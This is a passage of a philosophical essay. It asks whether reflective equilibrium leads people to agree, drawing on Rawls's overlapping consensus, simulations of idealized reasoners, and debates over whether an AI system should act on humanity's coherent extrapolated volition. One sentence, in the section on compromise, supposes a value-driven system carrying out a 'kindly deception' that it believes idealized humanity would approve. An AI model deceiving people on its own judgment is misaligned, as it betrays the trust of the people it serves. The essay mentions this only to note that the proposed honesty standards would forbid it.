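In his 1974 address "The Independence of Moral Theory", Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. Beisbart and Brun cite the address for his admission that there may be several equilibria. On this view, we have to find out whether people would converge, and the method doesn't fail if they don't.

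Rawls went further in *Political Liberalism* (1993). According to Lohse's *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (2024), he now held that free reasoning in a liberal democracy leads to incompatible but equally reasonable "comprehensive doctrines", moral outlooks such as a religious faith or utilitarianism. He counted the theory in his earlier book as one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* reports that he had found an inconsistency in that book and had to rework its argument that a just society would be stable.

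His new solution was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different outlooks each endorse the same political conception of justice from within their own outlook. If each citizen has also considered the others' views and arguments and is in equilibrium, the society is in what Rawls called "full" reflective equilibrium. ("Society-wide" is a clearer name, since a full equilibrium state in the formal model belongs to a single reasoner.) He wanted more than a truce between interests, because a truce can collapse when the balance of power shifts. But he made "no attempt to prove, or to show" that such a consensus would form.

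There are therefore two hopes to test. The strong hope is that reflection leads everyone to one moral theory. Rawls left open whether it would, and later thought such agreement unrealistic for a free society. The modest hope is that people with different moral theories can share one political conception.

### Agreement on justice alone

Most of the simulation results concern the strong hope, and they count against any guarantee of it. Even under Freivogel's most favorable weight setting, the two reasoners reached the same endpoint in only about a third of the pairs where each had a single full equilibrium endpoint. The results provide much less evidence about the modest hope, because his measures compare everything two reasoners believe.

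Suppose a pool contains a utilitarian doctrine u, a religious doctrine r and a political conception c that protects freedom of conscience. Each doctrine entails c, and the doctrines contradict each other. One citizen starts with only u and another with only r. Under the weights of Freivogel's main experiments, each adopts her doctrine as her only principle and accepts whatever follows from it:

| Sentence | Utilitarian citizen, start → end | Religious citizen, start → end | Penalty, start → end |
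|---|---|---|---|
| u | Accepts → accepts | Silent → rejects | 1 → 2 |
| r | Silent → rejects | Accepts → accepts | 1 → 2 |
| c | Silent → accepts | Silent → accepts | 0 → 0 |

The two citizens' similarity falls from 0.67 to 0.33. They are incompatible at both the start and the end, and they finish in different positions. The pair would fail on all three of Freivogel's measures, yet the two citizens have the kind of agreement that Rawls hoped for. The measures can also err in the other direction. Two citizens may count as compatible because one of them has no opinion about c, even though they then share no conception of justice.

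A better test would look at c separately. Betz's measure of density for a core of sentences does something like this for debates. Lohse has done it for citizens in equilibrium, using what Brun and colleagues describe as a piecemeal variant of the Beisbart-Betz-Brun model. His results fit Rawls's assumption that a citizen's outlook must support the political conception, not merely be compatible with it, but he treats them only as a benchmark because the model is so idealized.

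One of Freivogel's results does bear on the modest hope. On every subject he tested exhaustively, for each sentence, at least one reasoner rejected it in full equilibrium. If one of those sentences were the political conception, reflection could not bring every possible citizen to accept it. A citizen who starts out rejecting the conception, and accepts what follows from rejecting it, has nothing to revise. Rawls can reply that the consensus only has to include people with reasonable doctrines. That is a sensible limit for a theory of liberal democracy, but it makes the consensus depend partly on whom we count as reasonable.

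Consensus may also depend on how citizens grow up. Rawls suggested that many people come to value the principles built into their constitution for the good they do, without connecting them to a religion or philosophy. If they later find that the principles conflict with their religious or philosophical doctrine, they may revise the doctrine and keep the principles. Lohse objects that this explains how the beliefs arise, not what justifies them. Still, a shared political culture could give citizens similar judgments to start from, and in Freivogel's simulations, reasoners who started closer together tended to finish closer together.

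Rawls's suggestion also implies that citizens hold some political judgments more firmly than the rest of their outlook. The Beisbart-Betz-Brun model can't represent this because it weights all commitments equally. A programmer could increase the penalty for giving up a few political sentences and see whether reasoners revise their doctrines to fit them. If they did, the resulting consensus would depend a good deal on upbringing as well as on reflection.

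### What disagreement would show

Rawls could give up the strong hope because he claimed objectivity only for limited political purposes. That is harder for philosophers who claim more. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that claims about what people have reason to do presuppose that fully rational people would all want the same things done in any given circumstances. If they would not, there would be no reasons of the kind that morality needs. Sem de Maagt argues that if the same method supports two conflicting views, its support seems relative to whoever is using it, and therefore not objective. He and Brandt also object that a method with several possible endpoints gives people no way to resolve their disputes.

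If moral questions have true answers and two people reach contradictory views, at least one of them believes something false. If both used reflective equilibrium well, their use of it doesn't show which one. They may disagree because of where they started, how they weighed simplicity or some accident along the way, and these need not have anything to do with the truth. Surviving reflection is therefore weak evidence that a view is correct.

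About 31% of Freivogel's pairs of endpoints were compatible. Two error-free positions can't contradict each other, so each of the other pairs includes at least one position with an error, and at most 65% of the positions in all the pairs can be error-free. The same calculation gives at most 54% before reflection. The real shares could be far lower, and the calculation counts a position with one false sentence the same as a position with seven. But it shows that the method leaves room for a great deal of error even when it is carried out perfectly.

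But disagreement alone doesn't prove that a method fails to justify beliefs, and Beisbart and Brun cite Kelly and McGrath themselves in support. Two detectives who have interviewed different witnesses may each be justified in suspecting a different person. Kelly and McGrath are more troubled by the views a person can still hold after reflection, such as the conviction that killing at random is morally required.

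### The pluralist reply

Catherine Elgin, Tanja Rechnitzer and Freivogel accept that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one position. Beisbart and Brun developed this reply at length in 2024, arguing that incompatible views can both be justified because justification doesn't guarantee truth. They add that people may have different aims for a theory or different background theories, and that a method of justification shouldn't be expected to remove such differences.

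The comparison with evidence only partly supports the pluralists. The two detectives can exchange notes, and we would then expect them to agree or suspend judgment. Freivogel's paired reasoners already have the same arguments and weights, and differ only in their initial commitments. To defend both of them, a pluralist has to say that a judgment is a kind of evidence for the person who makes it, and that telling others about the judgment doesn't give them the same evidence. A critic who thinks initial judgments may be prejudices won't accept that.

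Pluralists also have to decide what to say about the person who believes in random killing. They could accept that her conclusion is not unreasonable, given where she started. Or they could follow Scanlon, who argues that someone can be well informed and search conscientiously for equilibrium without being justified in accepting the principles she reaches.

According to Beisbart and Brun, at least some of the commitments in the final equilibrium need credibility that does not come from their fit with the others, and this might be missing in such a case. Theories about perception, memory, testimony or intuition can help a reasoner decide which commitments have such credibility. Freivogel's program leaves this requirement out, so perhaps only some of the endpoints it finds would count as justified.

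This seems to me the best available answer to the random killer, but the more it depends on independent credibility, the less of the justification comes from equilibrium. A defender who adds this requirement has in effect answered no to the title question of Kelly and McGrath's paper, "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" The old disagreement could also return as a disagreement about which commitments are credible.

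The charge of relativism is easier to answer. Scanlon points out that if two equilibria are equally well supported, the conclusion is pluralism. The judgment that they are equally good can be as objective as the judgment that one is better. A method can be sound without settling every question, though this doesn't help someone who has to choose between the two equilibria.

### Fewer positions, opposite answers

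DePaul expected a few rival moral views, an outcome between the strong hope for consensus and the fear that anything goes. Freivogel thinks his results support this expectation. The median of 22 endpoints per subject seems high for "a few" when there are only seven sentences. But in the one subject that Freivogel shows in detail, his published quartiles imply that more than half of the 1,143 starts that reach full equilibrium end at one of the six most common endpoints. That is closer to what DePaul expected, although the quartiles don't show how different those six positions are.

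A fall from hundreds of starting positions to about twenty endpoints answers the critics' claim that there may be as many endpoints as starting points. It also has practical value, because twenty rival views are few enough for people to examine. But someone who wants to know whether the bystander may turn the switch gains little from learning that few overall views remain if some of them permit it and others forbid it. For the worries about truth and objectivity, contradictions between the endpoints matter more than the number of endpoints.

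Even so, the finding that every sentence and its negation survive somewhere is less damaging than it sounds, because one dissenter among a thousand reasoners would produce it. We need to know how the reasoners who take a side on a question divide. A split of 95 to 5 would suggest that reflection strongly favors one answer, while an even split would support the critics. Freivogel doesn't report these splits, though it should be possible to calculate them from his raw data. They would still describe a population with one reasoner at every possible starting point, which no human society resembles.

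Tersman gives a different reason to expect contradictory equilibria to be rare. He argues that the demand for coherence makes it unlikely that one person is justified in believing something while another is justified in denying it, and virtually impossible when coherence is high enough. The simulations can hardly test this argument, because it relies on holism, the idea that beliefs depend on their connections to many others, and the simulations use a pool of only seven sentences. Although contradictions remain even in full equilibrium states, where theory and commitments match perfectly, a reasoner with one principle and one or two consequences has very little to make coherent.

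### When disagreement is a reason to keep reflecting

Scanlon, like Tersman, treats a known disagreement as a reason to reflect further. He suggests that the people involved work out whether they started from different judgments, revised them differently later, or considered different principles. At each point where they differed, each person asks whether she made the better decision. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, similarly stresses the value of considering other people's beliefs.

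The reasoners from earlier sections show when this procedure is likely to help:

| Reasoners | What separated them | What they would find |
|---|---|---|
| E and F, who sorted cases in different orders | The order | F gave up an intuition to protect a verdict that rested on none |
| B and a copy of her whose tie went the other way | Chance | Nothing favored either choice |
| A and her twin | The weight of simplicity | Neither made a mistake by her own standard |
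| The two trolley reasoners who began with opposed judgments | Initial judgments | Each was faithful to what she first believed |

F has a clear reason to reconsider her verdict. B and her copy have reason to hold their conclusions less firmly, although Beisbart and Brun leave open whether known ties lower the degree of justification. In the last two rows, the comparison explains why the two people disagree but doesn't show either of them what to change.

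Cases like the last row are common in Freivogel's study. Under his main weights, 73% of the pairs in which each reasoner had a single full equilibrium endpoint had different endpoints. The two reasoners in each pair shared their arguments and weights, and neither had another full equilibrium to reach, so their disagreement came only from their initial commitments. If they followed Scanlon's advice, they would trace the disagreement to those commitments and then have to decide whether the other person's judgments gave them a reason to doubt their own.

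Suppose C and D do take each other's judgments seriously. C began with judgments about the judge and the bridge, and D began with one about the switch. These three judgments are compatible, and C and D came to contradict each other only through reflection. If they pool the three judgments and start again, both begin where A began and, under the same weights, finish where she did. They then agree completely, but D has given up the only judgment she contributed.

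A and B can't pool everything, because they disagree about the bridge. They could follow Tersman's proposal and set that judgment aside, keeping A's judgment that the judge must not frame an innocent person and their shared judgment about the switch. In the model, both then adopt the verdict about the judge as their whole theory, because one principle is more systematic than two, and drop the judgment about the switch, which they had shared before they reflected. They end in perfect agreement about the judge, with no opinion about the switch, the bridge or the principle.

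## Would idealized human values converge?

Rawls could settle for agreement on justice, but some writers on artificial intelligence hope for agreement on values in general. They think an AI system powerful enough to shape everyone's future should act on people's extrapolated values, meaning what people would value if they knew more, reasoned better and reflected longer. The system's task would be much simpler if everyone's extrapolated values were the same.

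### Coherent extrapolated volition

Later writers usually start from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004). Its first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

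To extrapolate someone's volition, the system works out what she would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more like the person she wishes she were, and had matured further in the company of other people. Ideally, the answer would match what we would find if we gave her new knowledge, let her think for a year or grow up for another fifty, and then asked her. Yudkowsky describes three things that can make the answer hard to use:

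- Spread is unpredictability. There may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You would turn the banana down if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

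"Coherent" describes the wishes that the system should act on. It isn't a prediction that all wishes will cohere. People's extrapolated volitions cohere on a question when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong opposition counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where volitions don't converge, the system should leave people's options open.

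Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to block something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He also wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate.

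So the proposal requires much less than universal agreement. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that a single grand theory of what we should care about existed. He expected convergence to be most likely on obvious necessities, and suggested that it might be enough to know, with 99% confidence, that about 80% of people would agree on a proposition. He meant the extrapolation as a first step, after which humanity could choose a better procedure, and later in the same essay he made his rules about coherence optional. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. But it also lists, among the main problems, the possibility that human values won't converge, and that problem affects any successor that relies on extrapolated values.

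### Reasons to expect agreement

People share a psychology. Yudkowsky argues that our common emotions are so familiar that we overlook them when we discuss morality, and he suspects that people in every culture wish to be better than they are (though he calls his evidence for this worthless). *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) contains a more specific argument. Many of our values serve other values, so anyone who knows some of them can infer the rest. For example, we can predict that people would want to prevent a catastrophe nobody has considered, because it would destroy things we know they care about. This supports convergence on what to avoid more strongly than on what to do once everyone is safe, when people no longer need the same means and can pursue different ends.

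Many moral disputes also depend on disputes about facts. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), using the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Such disputes would disappear if an AI system corrected people's factual mistakes, along with any reasoning errors they would recognize when pointed out.

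The last reason for optimism is that people would come to consider the same arguments. AI advisers might find arguments that no human has thought of and present them to everyone. Nick Bostrom has suggested that human brains may be bad at philosophy, in which case centuries of disagreement would be weak evidence of what better reasoners would conclude. Optimists can also point to the World Values Survey, which finds that societies tend to move from traditional to secular values as they industrialize, and towards self-expression as they grow richer.

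MacAskill and Moorhouse offer other explanations for that trend. Liberal values may have spread because of who won the major wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because trading partners have reasons to conform. These causes may not continue in a world transformed by AI. They also note that pressure to conform can change what people believe. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

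### Reasons to expect disagreement

People today agree on the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more directly. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that satisfied preferences matter would both cure diseases now. With enough power, the first might create beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences left, an outcome the second might find worthless.

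They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles, and humanity has hardly started walking. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. In Freivogel's simulations, something did pull the reasoners together, but most of them began far apart. If people begin close together, as the comparison assumes, Baumgaertner and Lassiter's reasoners are a better parallel, and they often diverged after starting from a shared rule.

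MacAskill and Moorhouse also give reasons to doubt convergence whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may find them so alien that they avoid learning them, or learn them and aren't moved. If there are none, too many questions remain open for different people to answer them all alike. Even two utilitarians who both want to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best, including some that no human has ever had, and on what kinds of brains or machines produce them most efficiently. People would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give simplicity compared with their initial intuitions. Reasoner A and her twin started with the same judgments but disagreed because they weighted these differently.

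In an earlier essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, so in their view even a small remaining disagreement may lose much of it. Yudkowsky's system, which would act only on coherent wishes, could still do a lot if people agreed about preventing plagues but disagreed about which pleasures are best. The two positions are therefore more compatible than they look, because people's values could overlap enough for Yudkowsky's system to act without converging in the way MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt they will.

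Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, questions whether even one person has a single set of idealized values. He imagines a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why. In Yudkowsky's terms, this wish is at a long distance. Carlsmith doubts that he should defer to this being. He can't settle this by checking whether its values are right, because on the view he is examining, the right values are whatever the idealized person ends up with.

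Someone therefore has to choose the procedure. We could rely on a person's present attitudes, but those may conflict or be mistaken. Relying on her idealized attitudes is circular, like using the best voting system to choose a voting system. Requiring the idealized person to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because a successfully brainwashed person could also approve of the brainwashing.

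Carlsmith adds that the result may depend on the order in which someone encounters arguments, books and experiences, even if she eventually encounters them all. Contributors to online forums have raised the same possibility, and have also suggested that a person's views might keep changing forever as she reconsiders old arguments. The Beisbart-Betz-Brun model rules this out because every revision raises a score, but nobody has shown that human reflection has anything comparable.

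But Carlsmith thinks that none of his plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, and he would usually trust them more than he trusts his present self. He concludes that he has to decide for himself how far to defer to them. If he is right, a person could reject the values she would reach after ideal reflection, even if everyone else would reach the same ones.

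Several recent papers reject the search for a common endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) says that people don't build their different moral cultures on a shared human core. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal treats an idealized state as a truer expression of human values than the messy preferences people have now. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims that inconsistent values help people adapt to circumstances no intelligence could foresee, so a superintelligence would have no reason to eliminate them. This argument would be a reason not to push people towards agreement, but it isn't evidence that they would fail to reach it if they reflected freely.

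### What carries over from the simulations

In both reflective equilibrium and Yudkowsky's extrapolation, a person revises her opinions until they satisfy standards she accepts, but extrapolation also makes her better informed, more intelligent and more like the person she wants to be. If she fits her judgments and principles together during extrapolation roughly as the simulated reasoners do, some of the findings apply to that part of the process.

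Perfect reasoning would not guarantee a single endpoint even for one person. Reasoner B reached either of two endpoints depending on how a tie was randomly broken, and E and F, who began alike, diverged at a choice point. Reasoning can't break a tie, so a system that followed only one path would treat a chance result as a person's considered wish. It could instead follow every path, as Freivogel's program does, and report the differences as spread.

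The system's settings may also affect how much agreement it finds. Giving everyone the same strong preference for simple theories would narrow the range of endpoints, as a high systematicity weight did in Freivogel's model. Some of the agreement the system reported would then come from the designer's choice. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to follow people's own wishes about how it should work. That would avoid imposing one preference on everyone, but it would preserve disagreements like the one between A and her twin.

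The same caution applies to people who mature together. In the precedent model, one early verdict could lead a whole group to a different rule. If an AI system simulated a single history in which humanity discussed its values for centuries, it might find near-unanimity on a point that another history would have settled the other way. It would have to run many histories and act only on what recurred. (If the simulated people were language-model agents, their agreement might also come from their shared training.)

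The percentages from the simulations can't be applied directly to human values. Freivogel used sentences with no content and started reasoners from every possible position. Human beings have similar bodies, fears and attachments, and their values cover a tiny part of the possible range. The models also treat all commitments as equally strong, while Yudkowsky's notion of coherence depends on how much people care.

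More importantly, the simulated reasoners never learn a new fact. If one of them started out believing that the diamond was in box A, and accepted whatever followed from that, she would still believe it at the end, because nothing in the model corresponds to opening the box. The simulations therefore don't test the effect of correcting factual errors, which is perhaps the best reason for optimism about convergence. A programmer could test it by making some sentences factual, linking moral verdicts to them, and having all the reasoners accept the true ones partway through. If most pairs then reached the same endpoint, ignorance would have caused much of their disagreement, but if they stayed apart, more information would not be enough to bring them to agreement.

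### What A and B would agree to

Suppose a system had to act only on what all endpoints share, and reasoners A and B of the trolley example were the whole population. Under the weights used before, they start and finish as follows:

| Sentence | A at the start | B at the start | A's endpoint | B's two possible endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: the judge must not frame the innocent person | Accepts | Silent | Accepts | Silent in both |
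| s2: the bystander may turn the switch | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts in one, silent in the other |
| s3: the bystander on the bridge must not shove the man | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Silent in one, rejects in the other |
| s4: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one | Silent | Silent | Accepts | Rejects in both |

For A alone, the rule would license everything in her endpoint. For B alone, it would license only the rejection of s4, which is all her two endpoints share. For both women together, it licenses nothing. Reflection removed the one verdict they had shared, that the bystander may turn the switch, which a system could have acted on if it had simply asked them beforehand.

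A looser rule would let the system act on any verdict that at least one endpoint includes and none contradicts. This is closer to Yudkowsky's idea, since he asks for an absence of strong opposition rather than unanimity. Under this rule, the system could act on s1, the ban on framing the innocent person, because B never forms an opinion about the judge. But if the system followed only one of B's paths, and the tie happened to leave her with s2, it would also find no opposition to s3, the ban on shoving the man. It would then act on s3, even though B rejected it at the start and would still reject it if the tie had gone the other way. If the programmer adds s5, the principle that a person may kill one to save five, A and B disagree about every sentence, so the system couldn't act on any of them even under the looser rule.

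Requiring unanimity works no better in a larger population. Freivogel's exhaustive tests left every sentence in dispute, so a system bound by this rule could never act. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by weighing how many people agree and how strongly, but someone then has to decide how much opposition is too much.

One contributor to the forum discussion *CEV* suggests reversing the order, so that the system first finds what humanity's present wishes have in common and then extrapolates. For A and B, the result depends on what counts as common. If only the judgment that both accept counts, the model starts from s2 and extrapolates to the position that the bystander may turn the switch and that s4 is false. If every judgment that neither disputes counts, the model starts from s1 and s2 and, as in the previous section, keeps the verdict about the judge and drops the one about the switch. The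 reversed order preserves some agreement in both cases, but the two results have no sentence in common.

Holding back isn't neutral either. If a system controlled the switch and left it alone because A and B disagreed, the five workmen would die, which is the outcome A's principle requires. Leaving options open works only for decisions that can wait.

### Compromise among endpoints

If extrapolated values don't converge, the people who hold them might still bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a more promising route to a very good future than convergence. In their example, most people want a pleasant, familiar world, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have all the others within reach, so each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Sometimes the same resources can serve both views, for example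 in a society whose members are both blissful and wise. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a similar trade between people who want the future to stay recognizably human and people who hope for successors with radically different values.

Such trades assume that the parties want different things. Two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have little to exchange, even though their values look alike. People with similar views can therefore find it harder to compromise than people whose views are far apart, and a similarity score wouldn't show this.

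They also assume that nobody profits from threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that even a few threats carried out could cancel much of the value of a good future, and they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats. Trade also requires enforceable agreements and widely spread power, since people without resources can't bargain for their views.

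Power also affects the terms of a deal. In Nash bargaining, a standard model of a fair deal, the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. Suppose two groups divide 100 units of resources and each values every unit equally. If both would get nothing without a deal, they split the resources 50–50. If one group could seize 40 units on its own and the other none, the first group gets 70, the value of x that maximizes (x − 40)(100 − x). The split changes even though both groups' values stay the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that timing matters, because people who would be content with a modest gain today might want a share of everything once they were rich.

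Majority rule is simpler but protects minorities less. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one coherent group, that group might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and that nothing in his proposal rules this out. He was unwilling to write a list of rights into the system because he expected to get some of them wrong.

Other writers would set some constraints that no bargain or vote could change. *Position* (2026) proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which are useful for almost any goal, and leaves room for different values beyond them. These standards would forbid a kindly deception that a system built on extrapolated wishes would carry out if it concluded that idealized humanity approved. The proposal assumes that designers can identify the right constraints in advance and are entitled to enforce them against what people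 would want on reflection. Yudkowsky tried to avoid giving designers that kind of authority.

A more decentralized approach does not rely on a single system. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint, and it aims for many actors pursuing different goals. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* proposes that people use reflective equilibrium to make their own moral views more coherent, then train different AI systems on the results. These systems would respect boundaries and monitor one another. This approach suits questions that people can answer separately, such as how to live their own lives, but it helps less when one decision affects everyone.

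A and B disagree about everything when s5 is in the pool, but they could try a trade. Suppose A cares most about the judge and B about the switch. They could agree that the judge will spare the innocent person and the bystander will turn the switch, which are two of the verdicts A held before she reflected. The model doesn't record how much either woman cares about each case, so we can't use it to tell whether they would accept. A might also refuse on principle, because she now believes that killing one person to save five is forbidden, and she may think she can't concede that in exchange for a better verdict elsewhere.
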